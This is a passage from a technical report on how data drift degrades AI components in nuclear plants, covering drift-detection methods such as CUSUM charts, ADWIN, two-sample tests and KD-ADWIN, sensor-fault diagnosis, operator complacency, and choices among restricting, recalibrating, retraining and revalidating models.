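AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's framework all link the data to the conditions in which the system will operate, but leave developers to decide how much future drift to include. A focused data set could meet their requirements for a narrow domain, and a broad one could meet them for a wider domain. The three documents differ somewhat in emphasis, so developers who over-represent leaks could defend the choice under AMLAS's heading of balance, but might have to explain to an aviation regulator why the data is still representative.

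None of the three was written for nuclear plants. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that an operator start with the closest existing standards, identify gaps where they cannot apply to AI, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk. An operator could treat sensitivity to drift as one of these gaps and submit the model's break points as evidence of how long its other test results should remain valid.

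## Detecting drift in operation

Break-point tests show how much drift a model can tolerate, but staff still have to notice when drift in the plant reaches that level. They usually rely on a monitor, a separate function that tracks the AI component and triggers a response when it detects a possible problem. Adelard describes three types. Environment monitors check the model's inputs, health monitors check its internal state, and behaviour monitors check its outputs. Staff can also measure the model's accuracy directly once they learn the true answers.

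### What each check can reveal

An environment monitor might check that reactor power is between 20% and 100%, or that recent readings have the same average as the training data. A health monitor might track how strongly the model favours one answer, or how much the answer changes when the inputs vary slightly. A behaviour monitor might reject a physically impossible flow estimate.

| What staff check | Input shift | Outcome-mix shift | Changed relation |
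|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, with enough readings | Usually, because faulty pumps produce different readings | Only if the inputs change too |
| Internal state | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if the inputs change too |
| Outputs | Sometimes | Usually, because the share of predicted faults changes | Only if the inputs change too, or if staff compare the outputs with an independent measurement |
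| Accuracy | Only if accuracy changes | Only if accuracy changes | Yes, if it makes answers wrong, but after a delay |

The last column holds because the model is frozen. If every combination of inputs occurs as often as before, so does every internal value and every output, even if the correct answers have changed. Suppose a pump classifier reports a fault whenever vibration is high. This happens 10% of the time, and 90% of the reports are right. After engineers fit the new bearings, only 20% are right. If vibration is still high 10% of the time, all three monitors will show the same results as before, and only an inspection of the pumps would reveal the problem.

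Detecting drift through inspections can take months. When the power station in the earlier example began to follow grid demand, the focused classifier's error rate rose from 1.95% to 6.7%. In 200 readings checked by inspection, engineers would expect about four errors before the change and 13 after it. If they raise an alarm at nine errors, they have about a 2% chance of a false alarm and an 8% chance of missing the change. At one inspection a day, 200 readings take more than six months. The engineers also have to inspect some pumps that the model classifies as healthy, because otherwise they won't find the faults it misses.

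### Adding up small deviations with a CUSUM chart

Input readings arrive much faster than inspection results, so most monitoring methods start with them. A fixed limit on single readings reacts late to slow drift, because each reading may be only slightly high. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up these small deviations. The monitor first converts each reading to

y = (reading − normal mean) / normal standard deviation.

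It then updates a running sum, which starts at zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + y − k).

The allowance, k, stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. It is usually half the shift that staff want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold, h.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an example with a normal mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh reading, when the sum is 0.14. The next five readings are:

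| Reading | Value | y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. None of the 15 readings in the example is more than three standard deviations from 50, so the usual fixed limits would not have raised an alarm.

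This chart detects only upward drift. A two-sided chart adds a second sum to detect downward drift. The table below gives the average number of readings before an alarm. The CUSUM figures come from SAS, a maker of statistical software, and the figures for fixed limits come from the textbook chapter.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | One-sided CUSUM | Two-sided CUSUM | Fixed limits at three standard deviations |
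|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 931 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A one-sided chart with these settings should therefore average about 931 readings between false alarms. The commonly quoted figure of 465 is for the two-sided chart. Both charts detect a shift of one standard deviation in about ten readings. Fixed limits detect very large shifts slightly faster, so plants often use them alongside the chart.

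Staff who want to know quickly whether a recalibration worked can restart both sums at h/2 instead of zero. This reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35. The average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

An exponentially weighted moving average is an alternative to CUSUM. It might give the latest reading a weight of 0.2 and the previous average 0.8. In the textbook example, it raised the alarm two readings earlier than CUSUM. But when their limits are set to give the same rate of false alarms, both methods take about ten readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

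These run lengths hold only if the readings are independent and staff know the normal mean exactly. If the true mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above their estimate, the one-sided chart raises a false alarm every 142 readings instead of every 931. An error of that size is typical when they estimate the mean from 16 readings. Readings taken a minute apart also tend to resemble each other, so a harmless fluctuation can push the sum up many times in a row.

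### What happens with 200 channels

A false alarm every 931 readings may be acceptable for one sensor. With 200 independent sensors, each on its own one-sided chart, there is a false alarm somewhere about every

931 / 200 ≈ 4.7 readings.

At one reading a minute, that is about 310 false alarms a day. Staff need two-sided charts for sensors that may drift in either direction, and these charts would double the number of false alarms.

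Raising the threshold reduces false alarms more than it slows detection. For the whole set to average one false alarm per 931 readings, each chart must average about 186,000 readings between false alarms. By a standard approximation, this requires a threshold of about 10.3 instead of 5. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then roughly doubles, to 21 readings. The extra delay matters little for a transmitter that drifts over months, but it could matter for a sudden fault.

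Real sensors are not independent. A change in reactor power moves dozens of readings together, so a single cause produces a burst of alarms. Monitoring the difference between each reading and its expected value at the current power avoids many of these alarms, provided the expected values are accurate.

### Adaptive windowing

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) needs no fixed normal mean. It compares older readings with newer ones and chooses for itself how far back to look:

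1. Add the latest reading to a window of recent readings.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points in turn.
3. At each split, compare the averages of the two parts.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, report drift and discard the older part. Otherwise keep the whole window and let it grow.

For readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one common threshold is

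√(ln(4N/δ) / (2m)), where m = (older readings × newer readings) / N.

N is the number of readings in the window, and δ sets the accepted risk of a false alarm. For example, if the window holds 1,000 readings that average 0.5, δ is 0.05, and new readings average 0.8, the difference exceeds the threshold after about 67 new readings. If the new readings average only 0.6, it takes about 1,600. The formula allows for readings that vary anywhere between 0 and 1. Versions that use the readings' actual variance detect a change sooner when the signal is steady.

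Once ADWIN has discarded the older readings, it uses the new level as its baseline and stops raising alarms, although a frozen model still depends on training data from the old level. After a year of slow drift, ADWIN may have raised several alarms for small changes, none of which shows how far the plant's readings have moved since training. Staff can keep a record of the alarms, or run a second test that always compares recent readings with the training data.

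### Comparing two samples with many inputs

A two-sample test makes that comparison directly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes a sample of training readings and a sample of recent ones from the same sensor. For every possible value, it computes the share of each sample that falls below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of training readings but only 50% of recent ones are below 60 bar, the gap at 60 bar is 0.2. With n readings in each sample, the test reports drift when the largest gap exceeds

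c × √(2/n).

For a 5% chance of a false alarm on one sensor, c is about 1.36. Testing 200 sensors this way would produce about ten false alarms per comparison. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 200 at 5%, each test may have only a 0.025% chance, which raises c to about 2.12. The table gives the shift in a normally distributed reading that would produce exactly the required gap.

| Readings in each sample | One sensor | 200 sensors |
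|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 standard deviations | 1.12 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A statistical test for drift can miss a substantial shift when samples are small, and it can detect shifts that hardly affect the model when samples are very large. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three detection methods on chest X-rays, including on the change caused by the arrival of COVID-19. The methods' success depended heavily on the number of images and on features of the patients. The researchers also found that tracking the model's performance alone was a poor way to detect data drift.

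Testing each sensor separately also misses changes in how sensors vary together. If two temperatures normally rise and fall together, and a fault makes them vary independently over the same ranges, each sensor still passes its own test. Engineers can instead train a second classifier to tell old readings from new ones, as in the earlier method for measuring the distance between two plants. They train it on half the readings and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 100 old and 100 new test readings, an accuracy above about 56% would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

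This is a single test however many sensors there are, so it needs no correction for 200 comparisons. But it needs enough readings to train the second classifier, and it will also detect harmless differences such as the season. Walker and colleagues suggest also checking individual readings by measuring how far each one is from the training data. One of their measures is the largest difference in any single input.

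### Alarms for harmful drift only

A change in the inputs does not necessarily make the model less accurate. If the station ran at low power less often, a two-sample test with enough data would detect drift, but the focused pump classifier would become more accurate.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) proposes an alarm based on the model's error rate. The method uses readings with known answers to calculate an upper limit on the error rate at launch and a lower limit on the current one. It raises an alarm when the current lower limit exceeds the launch upper limit by more than a tolerance. Staff can check these limits after every reading without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. With ordinary confidence limits, someone who keeps checking will eventually see an alarm by chance.

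Suppose the upper limit on the error rate at launch is 2.5% and the tolerance is one percentage point. The alarm then sounds once staff can be confident that the error rate exceeds 3.5%. If the true rate is 6.7%, an ordinary one-off test would typically need around 150 labelled readings to show that it exceeds 3.5%, and limits designed for continuous checking would need more. The method therefore still requires inspections.

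*WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) also tries to distinguish between the causes of drift. Its method adapts to mild input shifts by reweighting past examples, much as Shimodaira did in training. It raises an alarm when the data no longer fits after this adjustment, then tries to diagnose whether the relation between inputs and outputs has changed or the inputs have moved too far outside the earlier data. This would be useful at a plant, since a changed relation needs new labels, while unfamiliar inputs may need only a restriction on where the model operates.

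Both methods depend on how staff define harm. If a missed fault at low power is far more dangerous than any other mistake, an alarm based on average error may sound too late. Staff could give such a mistake 20 times the weight or track low power separately, but either approach relies on only a few readings.

### KD-ADWIN on a simulated reactor

*Online Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Power Plants via Hybrid Concept Drift* describes KD-ADWIN, a detector built by the Tsinghua team whose simulated reactor record appeared earlier. The detector uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a signal from noisy readings, to forecast the next value. Like ADWIN, it then compares the older and newer parts of a window, but it checks their variances as well as their averages. It also tracks how fast the forecast is changing and whether that rate is itself changing, which should reveal sudden faults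 sooner. Any of these checks can raise an alarm, and the limits adjust to the signal's recent variability.

One experiment compared KD-ADWIN with standard versions of ADWIN and KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a moving window. It used an artificial signal of 10,000 time steps and counted an alarm as correct if it came within 50 steps of a true change.

| Method | Changes found | Share of alarms that were correct | Time per reading |
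|---|---|---|---|
| KD-ADWIN | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.033 ms |
| KSWIN | 7 of 8 | 50% | 0.118 ms |
| ADWIN | 4 of 8 | 33% | 0.002 ms |

These results come from a single signal with few changes. A detector that finds eight out of eight changes could miss up to 31% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The description of the signal also lists ten changes, six sudden and four gradual, but the results include only eight.

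The researchers then used a full simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese design with six gas-cooled reactor modules. In one scenario, an operator wrongly increased the speed of the main helium circulator in nine steps, and KD-ADWIN raised 20 alarms. Some alarms came only from comparing averages and variances, and others only from checking rates of change, which supports using both methods.

In the other scenario, the sensor for helium flow began to drift exponentially at 120 seconds. The control system responded to the false reading by slowing the circulator, so the real flow fell. The plant's alarm sounded at 560 seconds, and the reactor shut down at 1,050 seconds, when the helium passed 790°C. KD-ADWIN raised 14 alarms. The first came as the drift began, when one of the rate-of-change checks briefly exceeded its limit, and several more came before the plant's alarm.

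How well the result applies to a real plant depends on which signal the detector received. The researchers describe a flow that fell smoothly. But when a controller holds a faulty reading at its target, as the operators did at Ringhals, that reading stays nearly steady while the true flow falls. If the detector was following the true flow, a real plant would need a second, independent measurement to reproduce the result.

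The study treats drift as a possible sign that the plant is behaving abnormally. For someone maintaining an AI model, drift may also come from a planned change that leaves the plant healthy but the model out of date. KD-ADWIN would raise an alarm in either case without distinguishing them. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for normal operation of the simulated reactor, and they leave improving performance on noisy signals to future work.

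### Telling a faulty sensor from a change in the plant

A rising vibration reading may come from a failing pump or a failing sensor. The model should react to a failing pump but ignore a failing sensor. No statistical test on that one reading can distinguish the two.

Redundant sensors help if they are independent. When three sensors measure the same quantity and only one reading changes, that sensor is probably faulty. If all three readings change together, either the quantity has changed or the sensors share a fault.

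Physical balances provide further evidence. Water that flows into a pipe must flow out unless it leaks or collects inside, and the power a reactor adds to the water must appear in the steam. The table shows how the venturi, a separate ultrasonic flow meter and the electrical output would respond to several changes at a plant. In this example, operators hold the venturi reading constant except when they deliberately raise the flow.

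| Change | Venturi reading | Ultrasonic reading | Electrical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators raise the flow and the reactor power | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Venturi fouls and reads high | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| Ultrasonic meter drifts high | Steady | Rises | Steady |
| Turbine loses efficiency | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Both meters drift high together | Steady | Steady | Falls |

The first four patterns are all different, so staff can identify the likely cause. The last two are identical, so staff need another measurement, such as a test of the turbine, to tell them apart. Similarly, Walker and colleagues base their approach to trust in AI on nuclear plant staff's habit of not relying on a single source of data for a decision.

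A mass balance is less precise than any of its sensors. Suppose a pipe splits in two and each of the three flow meters has a random error of 0.5 kg/s. The inflow minus the two outflows then has a random error of √3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87 kg/s, so a single comparison cannot reliably reveal a 1 kg/s fault. A CUSUM chart of this difference would detect the fault within about ten readings, on average. It would not raise an alarm when operators change the total flow, because the change cancels out. A leak would raise the difference as a faulty meter would, so staff still have to check the pipe.

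### When one faulty sensor makes others look wrong

A reconstruction model extends this idea to many sensors. Engineers train it on data from normal operation to estimate what each sensor should read, given all the readings. A large residual, the measured value minus the estimate, suggests a fault. Godbole and colleagues describe this comparison of measured values with fault-free estimates as the basis of advanced condition monitoring. The autoencoder, a common reconstruction model, compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds them.

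The estimates also depend on the faulty reading. Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, and the model estimates each one as the average of all three. If the first sensor reads 3°C high, every estimate rises by 1°C. The residual (the reading minus the estimate) is then +2°C for the faulty sensor and −1°C for each healthy one. The fault looks smaller than it is, and the healthy sensors appear to read low.

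Leaving each sensor out of its own estimate solves only the first problem:

| Method | Faulty sensor's residual | Each healthy sensor's residual |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | +2.0°C | −1.0°C |
| Average of the other two | +3.0°C | −1.5°C |
| Average of all ten, if there are ten sensors | +2.7°C | −0.3°C |

With an alarm limit of 1.2°C, the first method correctly identifies one faulty sensor, but the second reports three. Adding sensors reduces this effect because each one then has less influence on the average. Engineers can also remove the sensor with the largest residual and recalculate, which in this example returns the estimates for the healthy sensors to normal. Removing sensors this way is less reliable when several fail together, because their errors can give a healthy sensor the largest residual.

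Drift also affects reconstruction models. The KD-ADWIN study notes that many such methods assume that the data's statistical properties stay constant, so a change in how the plant runs can cause false alarms or hide real faults. A reconstruction model trained only on full-power data might give large residuals for many healthy sensors at low power. Its developers therefore face the same choice between focused and broad training data as the developers of the model it monitors.

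### How the training data changes the monitoring

The tank-temperature model shows how the choice of training data affects false alarms. Its focused version exceeds the limit on systematic error at a smaller offset in the precise sensor than its broad version does. Staff can look for an offset by averaging the difference between the two sensors. A single difference has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 0.32°C, so an average of ten independent differences has a standard deviation of 0.10°C. For a 95% chance of an alarm at the offset where the model reaches the error limit, the alarm limit has to be about 0.16°C below that offset.

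| | Focused version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Offset at the break point | 0.28°C | 0.50°C |
| Alarm limit on the average difference | 0.12°C | 0.34°C |
| False alarms when both sensors are healthy | About 1 check in 8 | About 1 check in 2,500 |

The focused version needs a tighter limit, so it has far more false alarms. Averaging 40 differences instead of ten would reduce false alarms to about one in every 26,000 checks. This works well for slow drift when there are plenty of readings, but it would delay the alarm after a sudden failure.

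Broad training data can hide slow degradation. Suppose the precise sensor reads 0.3°C high, and staff compare the model's estimates with an accurate reference thermometer. The focused version's estimates are 0.27°C too high, or 2.8 times their usual random error. The broad version's are 0.15°C too high, or about 0.95 times their usual random error. The one-sided CUSUM chart described above would detect the problem after about three readings with the focused version and about 11 with the broad one. The broad version does less harm in the meantime, but the sensor keeps deteriorating.

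The effect is worse if developers set the monitor's limits from the model's own training data. The broad data includes artificial offsets, which make the difference between the two sensors vary more. A limit of three standard deviations on a single difference would be 0.95°C with the focused data and 1.27°C with the broad data. The broad model's developers should instead set the limits from recordings made soon after calibration. The model can then tolerate a drifting sensor without the artificial offsets widening the monitor's limits.

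### Why Adelard warns against relying on the monitor

Adelard is sceptical of out-of-distribution detection, which is meant to flag inputs that differ from a model's training data. All the methods depend on the training data having the same distribution as the data in operation. If the training data has gaps, the detector may reject good inputs or accept ones that the model handles badly. Some methods also require changes to the model that may reduce its accuracy.

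Adelard concludes that developers should not rely heavily on such monitors at present. It recommends making the AI itself more robust to unfamiliar inputs and using the hazard analysis to examine what would happen if the AI failed on them. This advice favours broad training data where developers can obtain it, although broad data does not protect against a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

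Developers can also make the operating domain easier to check. For example, a plant can install lamps and measure the light level instead of having software judge each camera image. Developers could go further and allow only inputs they have already tested, but this would lose much of the benefit of using AI. A narrow range of allowed outputs is likewise easier to check and to show to be safe, but it leaves the model less room to improve on conventional control.

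### Operators who keep trusting the model

Adelard considers a conventional backup unlikely for a task that needed AI, so control will usually pass to a person when a monitor finds a problem. That person may still trust a model that drift has made worse. Adelard quotes a warning from CNSC, ONR and NRC that people who assume the machine is right may stop checking it and so no longer be an effective backup.

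This complacency also delays the detection of drift. Suppose a model produces 100 estimates a day, and operators check one in ten against an independent measurement. They need 20 days to collect the 200 checked readings used in the earlier example. If they check only one in a hundred because the model performed well in its first year, collecting those readings takes 200 days.

Drift may also produce no visible symptoms, since a wrong estimate can look plausible. Adelard therefore wants operators to be able to report a suspicion before they can prove an error, even if the investigation finds nothing. To investigate, they need records of past outputs. Periodic trend analysis can also reveal a bias too small to notice in any one estimate. But operators who have investigated hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the next alarm.

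Operators also need enough time to act. Adelard compares them to the safety driver of an autonomous vehicle, who must recognise unsafe driving early enough to stop the car. In the simulated sensor-drift case, 490 seconds passed between the plant's own alarm and the reactor shutdown. In that time an operator would have had to decide whether the sensor or the helium flow was at fault. Operators get less practice at such decisions the longer the model appears to work. Plants can counter this by fixing the number of independent checks in a procedure, so that operators do not make fewer checks as confidence in the model grows.

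## Responding to drift: repair, restriction and retraining

After an alarm, staff may need to repair a sensor, restrict the model's use, adjust its outputs or retrain it. Retraining is usually the slowest response, and it can make matters worse if a sensor is at fault.

Adelard distinguishes error control, which stops an error from causing more harm, from error correction, which changes the system so that the error does not recur. Staff can often start error control before they know the cause.

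### Choosing a response

Staff can confirm an alarm by repeating the check on a fresh sample. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it will give false alarms on two independent samples only 0.25% of the time. But if the test detects a real change 90% of the time, it will detect the change in both samples only 81% of the time. Where a wrong output could be dangerous, staff should restrict the model first and confirm the alarm afterwards.

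The timing of the change often suggests its cause. A jump on the day of a software update points to the update, while a slow rise since the last calibration points to the sensor. Staff can then check the likely cause against calibration records and independent measurements.

| Cause | First response | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Stop using the sensor, then recalibrate or replace it | Usually unnecessary after the repair |
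| Upstream software update | Reverse the update, or convert its data to the old format | Only if neither is possible |
| Input shift within the operating domain | Check accuracy in the conditions that have become common, and restrict the model if accuracy is too low | Once there are enough labelled examples from those conditions |
| Input shift beyond the operating domain | Hand over to a fallback | Only if the plant wants to extend the domain |
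| Outcome-mix shift | Correct the output probabilities for the new fault rate | Usually unnecessary |
| Changed relation | Hand over to a fallback and collect new labels | Once there are enough labels from after the change |

If several of these happen together, staff should repair the sensors first, because they need accurate readings to measure the other changes.

### Restricting the model or handing over

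Restriction can remove most of the errors immediately. Suppose the station that began to follow grid demand uses the focused pump classifier for 100 readings a day. The classifier makes about 6.7 mistakes a day, six of them in the 30 readings at low power. If staff stop using it at low power, it makes about 0.7 mistakes a day, but they have to assess those 30 readings themselves.

The plant can also reduce the model's authority. Adelard's levels of autonomy run from providing information, through advice and limited control, to full autonomy. A model that adjusts a valve could be limited to recommending adjustments for an operator to approve. After an update, the new version could start at the lower level and regain control once it has performed well.

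The most complete restriction is to switch the model off, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alert. This is safe only if someone can take over the model's task. Adelard expects operators to be able to do it themselves, manually or with conventional tools. They may lose that skill if the model works well for years, so the plant needs to schedule practice.

Staff can also roll back to an earlier version of the model. This works well if a recent update caused the problem, but it does not help if the plant has changed, because the earlier version learned from even older data.

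### Recalibrating the outputs or retraining

Recalibration converts a model's probabilities into more accurate ones without changing the model. Suppose a classifier gives three groups of pumps a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of a fault, but inspections show that 20%, 50% and 80% of them are faulty. The model has ranked the groups correctly, so converting the old figures to the new ones is enough. If all three groups have the same fault rate, no conversion can separate them, and the model needs retraining.

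Moderate shifts may need only recalibration, while severe ones may require retraining. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a decision rule on this difference and compares it with never updating the model and with updating it on a fixed schedule. The rule is based on how much the inputs have changed and whether the model has become less reliable.

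The rule compares each period with the one before, so it could miss slow drift. If a reading rises by 0.1 standard deviations in each period, no single comparison shows much change, but after 20 periods the reading has risen by two standard deviations. Like other checks on inputs, the rule could also miss a change in how the inputs relate to the correct output.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds a response for incomplete evidence. Its program retrains only if a detector detects drift, there are enough labels, and the current model's performance has fallen below a limit. If there is drift but too few labels, the program issues an alert and monitors the model more strictly for a set number of readings. It then retrains if enough labels arrive while the detector still detects drift. In a safety-critical plant, staff would need to combine the alert with a restriction, because an alert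 alone leaves the model in use.

### Why faulty readings must stay out of the training data

Suppose two transmitters measure the same pressure, and a monitoring model learns the normal difference between them. An alarm sounds if the difference is more than 0.3 bar from the model's prediction. One transmitter then drifts upwards by 0.1 bar a year. If the model is not retrained, the alarm sounds after three years.

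Now suppose developers retrain the model every year on the past year's readings. After the first year, it predicts a difference of 0.05 bar, the average for that year. During the second year, the true difference rises from 0.1 to 0.2 bar, which is at most 0.15 bar more than predicted. The gap stays this small every year because each update builds the latest error into the prediction. After ten years, the transmitter reads 1 bar high and the alarm has never sounded.

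Even with accurate labels, retraining can cause errors after a sensor is repaired. Suppose the precise sensor in the tank-temperature model reads 0.3°C high, and developers retrain the focused version on labels from an accurate reference thermometer. The model learns to subtract 0.3°C from that sensor's reading. When technicians later recalibrate the sensor, the model's estimate becomes 0.27°C too low and exceeds its 0.25°C error limit, even though both sensors now work properly.

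When a sensor has drifted, developers should set aside all readings taken since its last good calibration. They may be able to correct those readings later. If a transmitter was accurate in January 2025 and read 0.4 bar high in January 2027, steady drift would imply an error of about 0.2 bar in January 2026. But if the error appeared suddenly, this correction would make the readings from before it appeared less accurate, so developers should keep the original readings and check the corrected ones against another instrument.

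### How much history to use

Developers retraining a model again choose between focused and broad data when they decide how far back the data should go. The latest readings are focused on present conditions, while a longer history is broader but includes conditions that may no longer apply.

Suppose a model estimates a slowly changing quantity by averaging the latest n labelled samples. Each sample has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value moves by Δ between samples, always in the same direction. The samples are on average about n/2 steps old, so

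error = 1/√n + nΔ/2.

The first part is the typical random error, and the second comes from using old samples. With Δ = 0.001, the results are:

| Samples used | Random error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The best history length is n = Δ^(−2/3) samples, where Δ is the drift between one sample and the next. With Δ = 0.001, n is 100, which is just over three months of data at one labelled sample a day. If inspectors label eight samples a day instead, Δ falls to 0.000125 and the best history grows to 400 samples. Those samples cover only 50 days, and the error halves to 0.075.

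The true value keeps moving after developers freeze the model. At one sample a day, a year in service adds another 0.37 to the error, regardless of how much history they trained on. If drift is steady and in one direction, the time until the next update can therefore matter more than the length of that history.

Old data is more useful when past conditions recur. For example, a model retrained in September on the previous 100 days would have no winter readings. Developers can keep several years of data for seasonal effects and use only recent data to estimate a transmitter's current offset.

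### What theory says about learning under drift

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a classifier whose correct answers change gradually while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. Their method ignores examples beyond a certain age and chooses the model that disagrees with the fewest of the rest. The speed of drift is the share of inputs whose correct answer changes between one example and the next. To keep the chance of a mistake at or below ε, the method can tolerate a speed of up to

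a constant × ε² / (d ln(1/ε)),

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a model's flexibility introduced earlier.

For two simple types of classifier, Helmbold and Long also proved that no method can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it uses. Halving the permitted error cuts this limit to a quarter. If a plant changes faster than the limit, retraining alone cannot keep such a classifier within the permitted error. Staff would have to collect labels more often, slow the drift through maintenance or restrict the model.

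*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) considers a harder problem, in which the inputs can change too and there may never be an exactly right model of the chosen type. If a model type with VC dimension d is trained on the n most recent examples, limited data contributes an error of roughly √(d/n), and drift at rate Δ contributes roughly nΔ. The best n is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error limit is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). Halving that limit requires drift to be eight times slower. A model type with eight times the VC dimension needs twice as much history and still has twice the error limit.

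Developers rarely know Δ, and Mazzetto and Upfal's method avoids estimating it. The method starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the history, comparing the latest n examples with the latest 2n at each step. It stops when they differ by too much for chance to explain. With a simplified threshold of 4/√n, it would typically stop at 512 samples in the averaging example, where the error is 0.30. That is twice the lowest possible error, but well below the 0.53 from using 1,000 samples.

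Mazzetto and Upfal proved that their full method comes within a constant factor of the best error limit available to someone who knows the speed of drift. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, but readings taken a minute apart are not independent. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) adapts the approach to estimating the frequency of categories, such as types of fault, and can give a tighter error limit.

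### Why old hazardous events should stay

All these results concern average error, so following them could mean discarding the examples that matter most for safety. If 1% of samples come from faulty pumps, the latest 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no faults. When the history formula is applied to faults alone, the best number of faults is about five, because the drift from one fault to the next is about 0.1. Collecting five faults would take about 500 samples.

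Developers should keep records of rare hazardous events, however old they are. A leak today may produce much the same readings as one ten years ago, and the formula does not account for the harm of missing one. *Online Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Power Plants via Hybrid Concept Drift* describes abnormal events at nuclear plants as rare, diverse and often hard to label, so developers may be unable to replace the old examples. The paper's detector, KD-ADWIN, discards older readings after a change, as ADWIN does, and a retraining program that used the same window of data would lose the examples of old faults.

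If old records can't be used as they are, developers can convert the readings to the current calibration and, as with the new bearings, add an input that identifies the equipment fitted at the time.

### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

Suppose the station begins to follow grid demand three months after its yearly update, and that preparing and approving a new version takes nine months. On a yearly schedule, work on the next version starts nine months after the change, so the old model stays in service for 18 months after the change. If developers start within days of the change because of an alarm, the old model stays in service for only about nine months. At 100 readings a day, the old model makes 4.75 more mistakes a day than before the change, which adds up to about 2,600 extra mistakes on the yearly schedule and about 1,300 with the alarm.

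*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that theoretical studies typically ignore the delay between deciding to retrain and replacing the model. It adds that companies commonly retrain on a schedule, partly because there is little evidence on when another approach works better.

Developers who start updating a model early have fewer examples from the new conditions to train on. Drift alarms can also fail, whereas a schedule limits the model's age even if nobody notices any drift. A plant can use both by updating the model after a confirmed alarm and setting a maximum age for it.

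*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto, provides some evidence for updating models after an alarm. The researchers detected changes in demographics, sources of admission and laboratory tests by monitoring the models' inputs, without waiting for the patients' outcomes. Updating models in response to drift, along with adapting models between hospitals, significantly improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic was an unusually large change, so the benefit could be much smaller for slow drift.

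*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested whether the timing of updates matters as well as their number. Its program used the results of its earlier decisions to learn when to retrain the model. The program outperformed common rules, including a fixed schedule that updated the model equally often, even though labels arrived late. The tests used standard data sets rather than a safety-critical system. A nuclear operator would also have to justify relying on a program that learns its update policy from experience.

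### Why a small change can require complete revalidation

Retraining a model to correct one answer can also change others. Suppose a straight-line model is right for inputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but gives 4 for an input of 4 when the right answer is 5. Developers add this example and refit the line:

| Input | Right answer | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
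| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

The average squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.08, but three answers that were right are now wrong. In conventional software, a programmer could correct the answer for an input of 4 without changing the others.

The effects of similar changes in a large neural network are much harder to predict. Adelard warns that updates should be expected to introduce new errors, possibly on inputs that seem unrelated to the change. Kumar and colleagues measured a similar effect in the image experiments described earlier, where full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar images but less accurate on shifted ones.

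Developers should run the old and new versions of a model on the same tests and count the new errors separately. Suppose the old version makes 670 mistakes in 10,000 readings and the new one makes 450. The new version may have corrected 520 mistakes and introduced 300. Those 300 could be especially dangerous if operators have learned to trust the model on such readings.

Revalidation, or repeating the tests and analysis that justified the model, can take a lot of work. The earlier plan with different limits for hazardous and less serious failures needed 28,800 tests, which would take a person 480 hours to review at one minute each. Developers can rerun old tests automatically if they already have the right answers, but they need new tests for the conditions that prompted the update. According to Adelard, they may also have to repeat the hazard analysis if testing reveals new kinds of error.

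A change to the plant can require revalidation even if the model stays the same. If engineers replace a pump, for example, the old test data may no longer represent the plant. Developers need to keep the data, settings and training program for every version of the model so that they can tell which evidence still applies and reproduce an earlier version if necessary.

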